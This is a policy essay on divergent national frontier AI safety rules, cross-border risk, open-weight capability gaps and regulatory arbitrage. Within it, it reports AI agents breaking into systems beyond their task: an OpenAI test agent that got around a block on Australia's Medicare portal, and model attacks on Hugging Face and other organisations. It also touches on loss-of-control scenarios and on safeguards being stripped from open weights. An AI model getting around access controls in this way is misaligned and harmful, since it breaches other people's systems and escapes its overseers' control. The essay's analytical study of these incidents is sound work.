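# Differing national safety rules and the race to build advanced AI

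## National safety rules for advanced AI and where they differ

Governments set safety rules for the most capable AI systems at different speeds and in different terms, while the companies that build those systems compete to be first. If one country requires developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities and fix any problems before release, and another country does not, a developer in the second country can release months earlier. If that developer's model then helps someone break into hospital networks, many of the victims may live in the first country. It is unclear whether the first country's rule still protects anyone in that situation, and whether its government can keep the rule without its developers falling behind foreign competitors.

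Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. A safety standard is a requirement meant to make severe harm from these models less likely. It may require tests, safeguards, audits or incident reports, or limit development itself. Left to themselves, developers will probably do less to prevent harm than the public would want, because much of the possible harm is an externality, meaning that it would fall on others and not on the developer. Governments usually deal with an externality by making whoever causes it pay or by forbidding the act. That works only where the government has authority, which it may not have over a developer abroad.

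### Strictness, subject matter and enforcement

Regulatory divergence means that countries differ in how strict their safety standards are, what the standards cover, or how authorities enforce them. Actual rules do not fit neatly on a single scale from strict to lax, although people debating divergence tend to assume they do.

Rules on outside audits show most plainly how frontier AI rules differ in strictness. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier rules as they stood in June 2026. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Drafts of both laws included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it amid industry opposition.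 The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluation but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already accepted as safe or who cannot find qualified experts.

The EU code is stricter than New York's act about which incidents a developer must report, but more lenient about how soon. The code covers more kinds of incident, down to a single death, which must be reported within ten days, or serious damage to property, which must be reported within fifteen. New York's act gives the developer 72 hours, or 24 when someone's life is in immediate danger.

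The rules differ more in which harms they cover. The US state laws address a short list of disasters: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model itself. They count an event as catastrophic at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists Chinese requirements to file algorithms with the regulator, label synthetic content and, under a trial guideline of April 2026, set up an ethics committee. Government-organised experts must also review systems that can sway public opinion or make autonomous decisions in safety-critical settings. Most of these requirements concern what a service does to its users. Whether China is stricter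 than California therefore depends on the harm in question.

The rules also cover different models. Legislators measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations. California's and New York's rules begin at 10²⁶, and their main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen were between the two. The true counts are probably higher because developers often keep the number of operations secret, but on these estimates the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as the states' threshold. The European AI Office, the EU body that supervises frontier developers, can also designate a smaller model for the heavier duties. California considered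 a weaker version of that power but dropped it.

Countries with similar rules can enforce them differently. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the market. According to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, the maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

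The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI (GPAI) on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities, which enforce other parts of the AI Act, have moved more slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point that was due in August 2025, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). This delay has little effect on frontier developers because the AI Office supervises them directly.

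### What binds a frontier developer in December 2026

| Place | Main duty | Status and start | Penalty | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Law; duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Unsettled; the Act exempts some research |
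| US, federal (White House Accord) | Internal controls, internal oversight team, outside audit, board committee | Pledge; signed 29 September 2026 | None | Yes, on paper: controls apply during training |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, report risk assessments and critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Law; 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes: developers report on risks from internal use |
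| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Law; January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, as announced at signing | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit | Law; audits from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| China | File algorithms, label AI content, carry out ethics review | Law and regulation; generative AI measures since 2023, amended Cybersecurity Law since 1 January 2026 | Warnings, suspension of service, fines under other statutes | Mostly no: the 2023 measures apply to public services |
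| UK | No duty specific to frontier models; companies have pledged to publish safety frameworks | Pledge; May 2024 | None | Partly: the pledge extends to risks during training |

The EU dates come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which also explains that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place when other parts of the Act were postponed this summer. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives the start dates for the three American states, and ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) sets out the Californian duties. The British pledge is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It adds little that is specific to Britain because 20 companies from several countries signed it.

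The last column matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The European Commission wrote to both companies in October. It has so far only asked for information, but it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg story. The AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would extend the Act to models that no customer has used. California's statute is more explicit, since it requires large developers to send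 the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. China's 2023 measures, by contrast, exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

No rule in the EU or the US makes a frontier developer wait for official approval before release. China comes closest, since local regulators have acted against services that launched without filing. The White House considered a compulsory review in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access, CSIS reports. But in the same month, the US government imposed a binding export control that denied anyone without US citizenship access to Mythos and a related model, Fable.

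### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The nearest thing the United States has to a federal AI safety standard is a document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describe its four layers of controls and audits.

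The bottom layer is technical controls inside the company. Developers are to monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The next layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes those that don't. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. The top layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

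On paper, the Accord is stricter than Californian law because it calls for an outside audit, which California leaves optional. But a company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty under it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment, though Trump calls it "morally binding". The Accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no test method, so one company's audit may be far easier to pass than another's. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly on standards, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

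The companies added deadlines to the Accord on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies met the deadlines, though judging the quality of the audits will take longer.

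Congress could replace the pledge with a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would leave more protective state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's other sponsor, a Republican, has not endorsed the outline. Crowell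 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

The state laws still stand. The administration has tried to override them with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. AI rules therefore also vary considerably within the United States.

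### Agreement on principles, disagreement on rules

Governments agree more about what they want from AI than the table might suggest. Forty-seven of them have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which call for inclusive, fair, transparent, safe and accountable AI. To test how far that agreement extends to law, Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss-based tracker of digital regulation, read 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 regulatory requirements that put the principles into effect.

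National AI rules differ in the principles they emphasize, the tools they use, and the details of those tools. Over 30% of China's requirements concern fairness, compared with 15% of the EU's, while over 40% of the EU's concern accountability. Both China and the EU pursue fairness through non-discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. Their non-discrimination rules also differ. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and prohibits recommendation services from discriminating on price. The EU bans social scoring and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data.

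Two countries' signing the same principles is thus weak evidence that they will regulate alike. However, the study covers AI rules in general, from around 2024, before any of the three US state laws existed. It also counts requirements rather than measuring how strict they are, and a country could have few safety requirements that are still demanding.

CSIS found considerably more agreement on frontier models. Nearly all of the nine frameworks it compared contain the same four measures: a written safety framework, its publication at least in part, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them. CSIS attributes this agreement to a small group of people and companies that took part in several of the processes at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a failed California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic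 lobbied on most of the texts.

The two findings are compatible. None of the nine frameworks is Chinese, so CSIS observed convergence among Western rulemakers who share advisers and regulate some of the same companies. Fritz and Giardini compared governments that share much less. The convergence is also mostly procedural. A duty to write and publish a safety framework largely lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can comply while running very different risks.

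The second part of University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces some of the remaining differences between the rules to the EU's commitment to fundamental rights, the American preference for private initiative and the Chinese government's concern with social stability, as well as to differences in industry and institutions. Governments are unlikely to give these up for a common AI rulebook, but they can still make their rules compatible, as Fritz and Giardini recommend. In California, for example, a developer may meet its duty to report incidents by following a similar or stricter federal rule once the state's emergency office has approved that rule, according to Baker McKenzie.

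### Where the developers are

A difference between two national rules matters most when at least one of them applies to frontier developers. Chee, Koh and Lee (2026), in *Global tug of war over AI rules*, place most frontier work in the United States. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all headquartered in California, so that state's law has an importance out of proportion to its fines. The other main group of developers, which includes DeepSeek, is in China. Google's DeepMind laboratory is in London, but its parent company is American.

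The differences in rules that affect how companies build models are mainly between the United States and China and, within the United States, between binding state laws and a voluntary federal pledge. The EU has fewer developers of its own and matters mostly as a market for American and Chinese companies. If Argentina and Indonesia adopt different frontier rules, their citizens may get different products, but few developers will build a model differently as a result. Countries with no developers today could matter later if they attract some.

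A laxer rule abroad could weaken a stricter one at home in several ways. A model built under the laxer rule can harm people in the stricter country. Developers can move their work, or the riskiest part of it, to the laxer country. The stricter government may loosen its rule for fear of losing companies, investment or military advantage. Rivals under the laxer rule can overtake developers who comply with the stricter one, so that the most capable systems come from companies the stricter rule does not bind. But a strict rule in a large market can also raise standards abroad.

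## When harm crosses borders

Because a government has little authority over developers abroad, a strict rule may not protect the country that adopts it. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached neighbouring countries that had no authority over Soviet reactors. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, argues in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from misuse and loss of control of powerful AI unless they cooperate. How much a country can do alone depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

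### Combining the risks from several developers

Suppose that each developer has some chance each year, pᵢ, of causing a disaster that reaches every country. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that a disaster at one developer makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Each term (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one developer gets through the year safely. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers, which gives the chance that they all do.

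In this invented example, nine developers work under strict rules and each has a 1% chance of causing harm in a given year, while a tenth works under a lax rule and has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of the ten causes harm that year is 0.99⁹ × 0.90, or 82.2%, so the chance that at least one does is 17.8%. The table shows how different improvements change this combined risk.

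| Change | Combined yearly risk if independent | Combined yearly risk if fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 10% |
| One strict developer goes from 1% to zero | 17.0% | 10% |
| All nine strict developers go from 1% to zero | 10% | 10% |
| The lax developer goes from 10% to 1% | 9.6% | 1% |

Bringing the lax developer up to the standard the other nine already meet does slightly more good than making those nine perfectly safe. Even the strictest rule in a country that hosts one of the nine would lower the danger to its citizens by less than one percentage point.

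Strict rules still help. When the individual risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum (19% here), so removing a percentage point from any developer's risk lowers the total by nearly a point. The lax developer matters most only because it has the most risk to remove. A country that hosts many of the riskier developers can therefore greatly reduce the risk to itself and everyone else without foreign help. The United States is in that position, as is China to a lesser extent.

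The independence assumption is doubtful because developers use similar methods and training data and may share the same flaws. The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme, in which anything that causes a disaster at a strict developer also causes one at the lax developer in the same year. Overlap lowers the chance of any disaster in a given year, though several may happen at once. In that extreme case, further effort by the nine strict developers does not make a disaster-free year more likely.

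The formula also assumes that when one developer's risk changes, every other developer's risk stays the same. But a strict rule in one country might lead foreign rivals to copy its safeguards, or to hurry because they see a chance to get ahead. Either response could matter more than the rule's direct effect.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Protection from a worldwide disaster is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways individual contributions to such a good can combine. They may add up. The smallest contribution may determine the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Or the largest may determine it, as when one person's success is enough for all.

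Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies these categories to states. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on adding up states' efforts. Deflecting an asteroid, an example from the research group AI Impacts (2016), needs only a single best effort. Barrett adds a category for mutual restraint, in which states provide the good by not doing something, such as building nuclear weapons.

Hirshleifer concluded that people tend to provide too little of any public good, but that the shortfall is smaller in the weakest-link case and larger in the best-shot case. Someone who contributes too little in a weakest-link case immediately lowers their own protection, whereas someone in a best-shot case can hope that another person will provide the good. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

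The encouragement is limited for AI because it depends on the participants wanting roughly the same level of protection. A government that thinks the danger is small, or the reward for speed large, will choose a low level, leaving everyone else with that level too. A state can compel a laggard within its own borders. As Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), no world government can do the same to countries, so any agreement between them has to give its members reasons of their own to comply.

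The harm determines which of Hirshleifer's categories applies to AI. Misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. A criminal who wants help with an attack will choose the most permissive model that is good enough, so nine careful developers offer little protection if a tenth has an equally capable model without safeguards. A strict rule still helps as long as it covers every model that is capable enough.

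The total harm from accidents is roughly the sum of the harm each developer causes. If a developer's safeguards stop its agents from accidentally entering other people's systems, that benefit remains even if a rival is careless. A country's strict rule prevents only the accidents that developers in that country would have caused, so it is most useful in a country with many developers and almost useless in a country with none.

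Loss of control is harder to classify. If a single system beyond human control could do irreversible damage everywhere, the least careful developer able to build one determines the risk for the whole world. AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, notes that one actor with good intentions may be enough to cause such damage. But research on how to keep such systems under control resembles a best shot, because everyone can use a method that one laboratory discovers and publishes. A strict country can fund that research by itself. Developers elsewhere still have to apply the method, and if it makes their models slower or more expensive, loss of control becomes a weakest-link problem again.

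### The unilateralist's curse

A country can cause harm across borders without being reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members want only the common good and can each take some step alone. They show that the group will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and one nation does so although the other nineteen judge it unwise.

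Their model also applies to five developers, each deciding whether to publish the parameters of a dangerous model. Suppose the true value of publication to the world is −1, a net harm. Each developer estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. That takes an error of more than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵, or 57.8%. With four developers it is about 50%, and with ten about 82%. The chance rises because more developers means more chances for someone to be wrong, even though none of them has become more careless.

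If one of the five developers is in a country that forbids publication, the risk falls from 57.8% to about 50%. If two are, it falls to about 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member of a group should become more cautious as the group grows. Under their assumptions, a member of a pair should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Few people could do this calculation in practice. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, offers the simpler remedy of deferring to existing laws or customs wherever the problem would disappear if everyone did so. A national law fails that test when some of the developers are abroad.

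The model probably overstates the effect of honest error, since developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. It also leaves out self-interest, which would make publication more likely if it brings customers or prestige. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a serious objection to conformity as a general habit. It has less force for irreversible acts, such as publishing an AI model's parameters, where their paper finds the problem sharpest.

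### How quickly capability spreads through open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. The developer permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, ban customers, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, all of which it could do if it kept the parameters private.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on long attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had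 measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September estimate from Mozilla of just over four months. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI saw it narrow on cyber tasks, but Epoch AI's estimate for general capability was lower in October 2025, at about three months.

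Test scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI also cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Still, all these estimates put the gap at months, while a law typically takes years.

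The country where a model is released can stop the developer from publishing it, or require safeguards first. Once the model's parameters are public, that country has little control over them. People abroad can copy the files, run them on their own computers and remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Versions altered in this way are already available on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware. If a country with stricter rules bans use of the model, the ban will bind its companies but is unlikely to stop a criminal with a private server, especially one in another country.

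Most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, so Chinese rules on publication matter more here than European or American ones. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A strict rule on closed models therefore gives defenders time. AISI calls the gap a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. They may not use this period well. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

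Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned American officials about Chinese open-weight models, but both companies stand to lose customers to those models, which is a reason to check their claims. AISI, which sells no models, reached its estimate independently, however.

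### AI agents that reached foreign systems in 2026

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block, though nobody had told it to attack anything.

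The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The case is more worrying for what it revealed about notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from papers that the Australian government released in November:

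| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
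| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public |

Australia waited twelve weeks for its first notice, including four after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI said it had wanted to establish more of the facts. The government then took another nine days to inform its own AI Safety Institute, so earlier notice from OpenAI would not have eliminated the whole delay.

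At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Tom's Hardware reports that Canadian government systems were also affected. The true number may be higher, because the count comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, which was still under way in October. OpenAI later paused some training.

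Australia had some power to respond. It set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and considered whether OpenAI had committed an offence, since Australian law prohibits breaking into computers. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the taskforce was also to examine whether that law suits AI agents. It may not, because laws against hacking usually assume a person who meant to break in. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer Parliament's questions, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome compulsory incident reports, which the government is considering.

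All of this came after the event. Preventing it would have meant requiring safeguards on an internal test at a company in San Francisco, and only American authorities are well placed to inspect such a test. California's law covers risks from internal use, but developers report them to California. If an agent enters a foreign government's systems, that government depends on the developer to tell it or on its own staff to notice.

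Australia could improve its own defences. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected government site, and Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in website security. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the victims to pay for a risk that the developer created.

### Harms that stay at home

Many AI harms do not cross borders in this way. If an employer in France uses a biased hiring program, the employer and most of the applicants it rejects are in France. A French or European rule can protect them even if the rest of the world has none. The same goes for a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice or a company that mishandles its customers' data. Even if the model is foreign, someone has to offer the service in the country, and the authorities there can fine or block that provider.

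*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assesses how much countries would gain from common rules in nine areas of AI policy. It considers harm across borders, companies' ability to move to countries with laxer rules, governments' uneven capacity, and the need for systems to work together. It rates the gains as high for model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, but low or mixed for data privacy and reducing bias.

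That second group closely matches the content of the frontier laws in the EU, California and New York. The reply is therefore right about much of AI regulation but weakest for the standards meant to prevent the gravest harms. The Medicare case, for example, does not show that Australia's privacy or consumer laws are useless against AI, but those laws cannot be expected to stop an agent being tested in California.

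Few countries build frontier AI, and the rest, including Australia, mainly use systems from abroad. The Oxford paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* identifies this disparity as an obstacle to cooperation. A stricter American rule would protect Australians at no cost to Australia, while American companies would bear most of the expense. American legislators answer to American voters, so they have little reason to consider the benefit to Australians when deciding how strict to be.

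## Whether developers move to countries with laxer rules

American companies would bear most of the cost of a stricter American rule, so they would have a reason to move. Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding strict rules by placing an activity where the rules are laxer. A developer can do this without moving its headquarters.

### Five forms of regulatory arbitrage

Moving can free a developer from rules that depend on where it builds or tests a model, as a national limit on training would. Other rules, including most of the EU's duties, depend on where it sells the model. A company that moves from San Francisco to Dubai must still follow EU rules if it sells in Europe, while one that stays in San Francisco and tests models there must follow American testing rules even if it stops selling in Europe.

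| Form | Main cost to the developer | Rules it can escape | Rules it cannot escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Chips, investors and the home government's goodwill | Those on companies based in the country | Those on sales there |
| Moving the training | Building or renting data centres abroad | Those on training in the country | Those on sales, or on the company wherever it trains |
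| Moving staff | Recruitment, visas and split teams | Those on research and testing in the country | Those on sales, or on the company as a whole |
| Releasing elsewhere first | Sales lost during the delay | Those on sales, for a time | Those on development |
| Withholding the product | All sales in that market | Those on sales | Those on development |

A company can move its training by renting computing power in another country. Chinese companies do this to get around American limits on chip exports. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule mainly to stop them, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. These companies are avoiding an export control, but a developer could avoid a safety limit on training in the same way.

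The November rule also suggests how a government could close that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to a company, if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can cover chips already installed abroad. A safety rule that similarly applied to developers wherever they trained their models would remove the benefit of moving only the training.

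Moving staff is cheaper, but a developer that moves only its staff avoids few of its home country's rules. Researchers in London may still need access to a model on American servers, and the American government can restrict that access.

The clearest examples are of companies withholding products from places with stricter rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld new AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. That uncertainty went beyond AI safety rules. Apple blamed an EU competition law when it delayed features in 2024. Withholding a product leaves the strict country's rule intact, but its residents lose the product and can still be harmed by the model's use elsewhere.

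### When relocation makes a rule backfire

When one country's rule stops an activity, the leakage rate is the share of that activity that reappears in another country. A high leakage rate makes the rule less useful, but the rule makes the world less safe only if the activity is also more dangerous where it reappears.

Suppose a rule stops A units of activity at home, each carrying risk r. A share L of them reappears abroad, where each unit carries risk R. The change in total risk is

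L × A × R − A × r

This is positive, meaning the rule backfires, when

L × (R / r) > 1

In a hypothetical example, a rule stops 100 units of activity that each carry one unit of risk, but 40 units reappear in a country where each carries three. The rule removes 100 units of risk at home and adds 120 abroad, so total risk rises by 20. When activity is three times as risky abroad, the rule increases total risk if more than a third of the activity moves there. If the activity is equally risky in both places, the rule increases total risk only if more activity appears abroad than it stopped at home.

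This test leaves out the activity that stays. Suppose another 900 units remain in the strict country and the rule makes each 5% safer. That removes 45 units of risk, while the activity that moved adds 20, so total risk falls by 25. A rule that makes most developers somewhat safer can therefore reduce total risk even if a few leave, but a ban has no such benefit to offset the risk added by those who move.

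No one appears to have estimated L or R / r for any frontier safety rule. R / r would probably be close to 1 if a careful developer moved and kept its staff, methods and safeguards. It could be much higher if the work passed to a less careful developer, or if nobody in the new country inspected the work.

### Evidence from polluting industries

Economists have tested for decades whether environmental rules push polluting industries to places with weaker rules, known as pollution havens. These studies are the best available guide to how much activity moves when rules differ.

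The largest effects are within a single country. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used 1.75 million observations of American factories. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter oversight on polluters in counties that failed federal air standards, and he compared their growth with that of similar polluters in counties that met the standards. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that production may have moved to the cleaner counties, so the figures do not measure a national loss.

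Fewer companies appear to move abroad than within a country. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared companies that the Clean Air Act affected to different degrees. Regulation led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Companies looking for the weakest rules would be expected to favour developing countries, but these companies did not. Neither figure is a leakage rate, which would compare the added foreign output with the output lost at home.

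*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) looked at trade instead, using American imports from Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the increase in costs explained a change in net imports equal to about 10% of the growth in trade.

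Relocation can cause serious harm in particular cases even if its average effect is modest. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, its exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries. Babies born within two miles of those plants had worse health at birth than babies born slightly farther away. Air near the affected American plants became cleaner, but some of the harm moved to Mexico. The comparison does not establish whether total harm rose.

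*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Ederington, Levinson and Minier, offers an explanation for why pollution rules usually have little effect on where industries locate. Pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and the industries that pay most for it tend to be the hardest to move. Frontier training is also hard to move because it needs enormous data centres and the electricity to run them. But a trained model is far easier to move than a car battery, since its developer can serve customers across the world through the internet.

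The cost of AI rules is less certain. Publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, so the pollution studies suggest that few developers would move to avoid it. But a rule that delayed every release by six months could make a developer lose its lead. Few environmental rules carry that risk, so the studies are a much weaker guide to how developers would respond.

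### The threat of departure and the record so far

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. It names no developer that has moved for this reason.

Lancieri and colleagues raise a similar concern by treating regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade the rules, or leave the market. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce its rules more aggressively, perhaps beyond its borders. In this framework, the Trump administration's removal of federal AI safety measures in January 2025 may have encouraged companies to shift operations to the United States. Lancieri (2025) adds in *AI regulation* that differing rules leave room for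 arbitrage, but governments' attempts to prevent it can split the world into separate markets.

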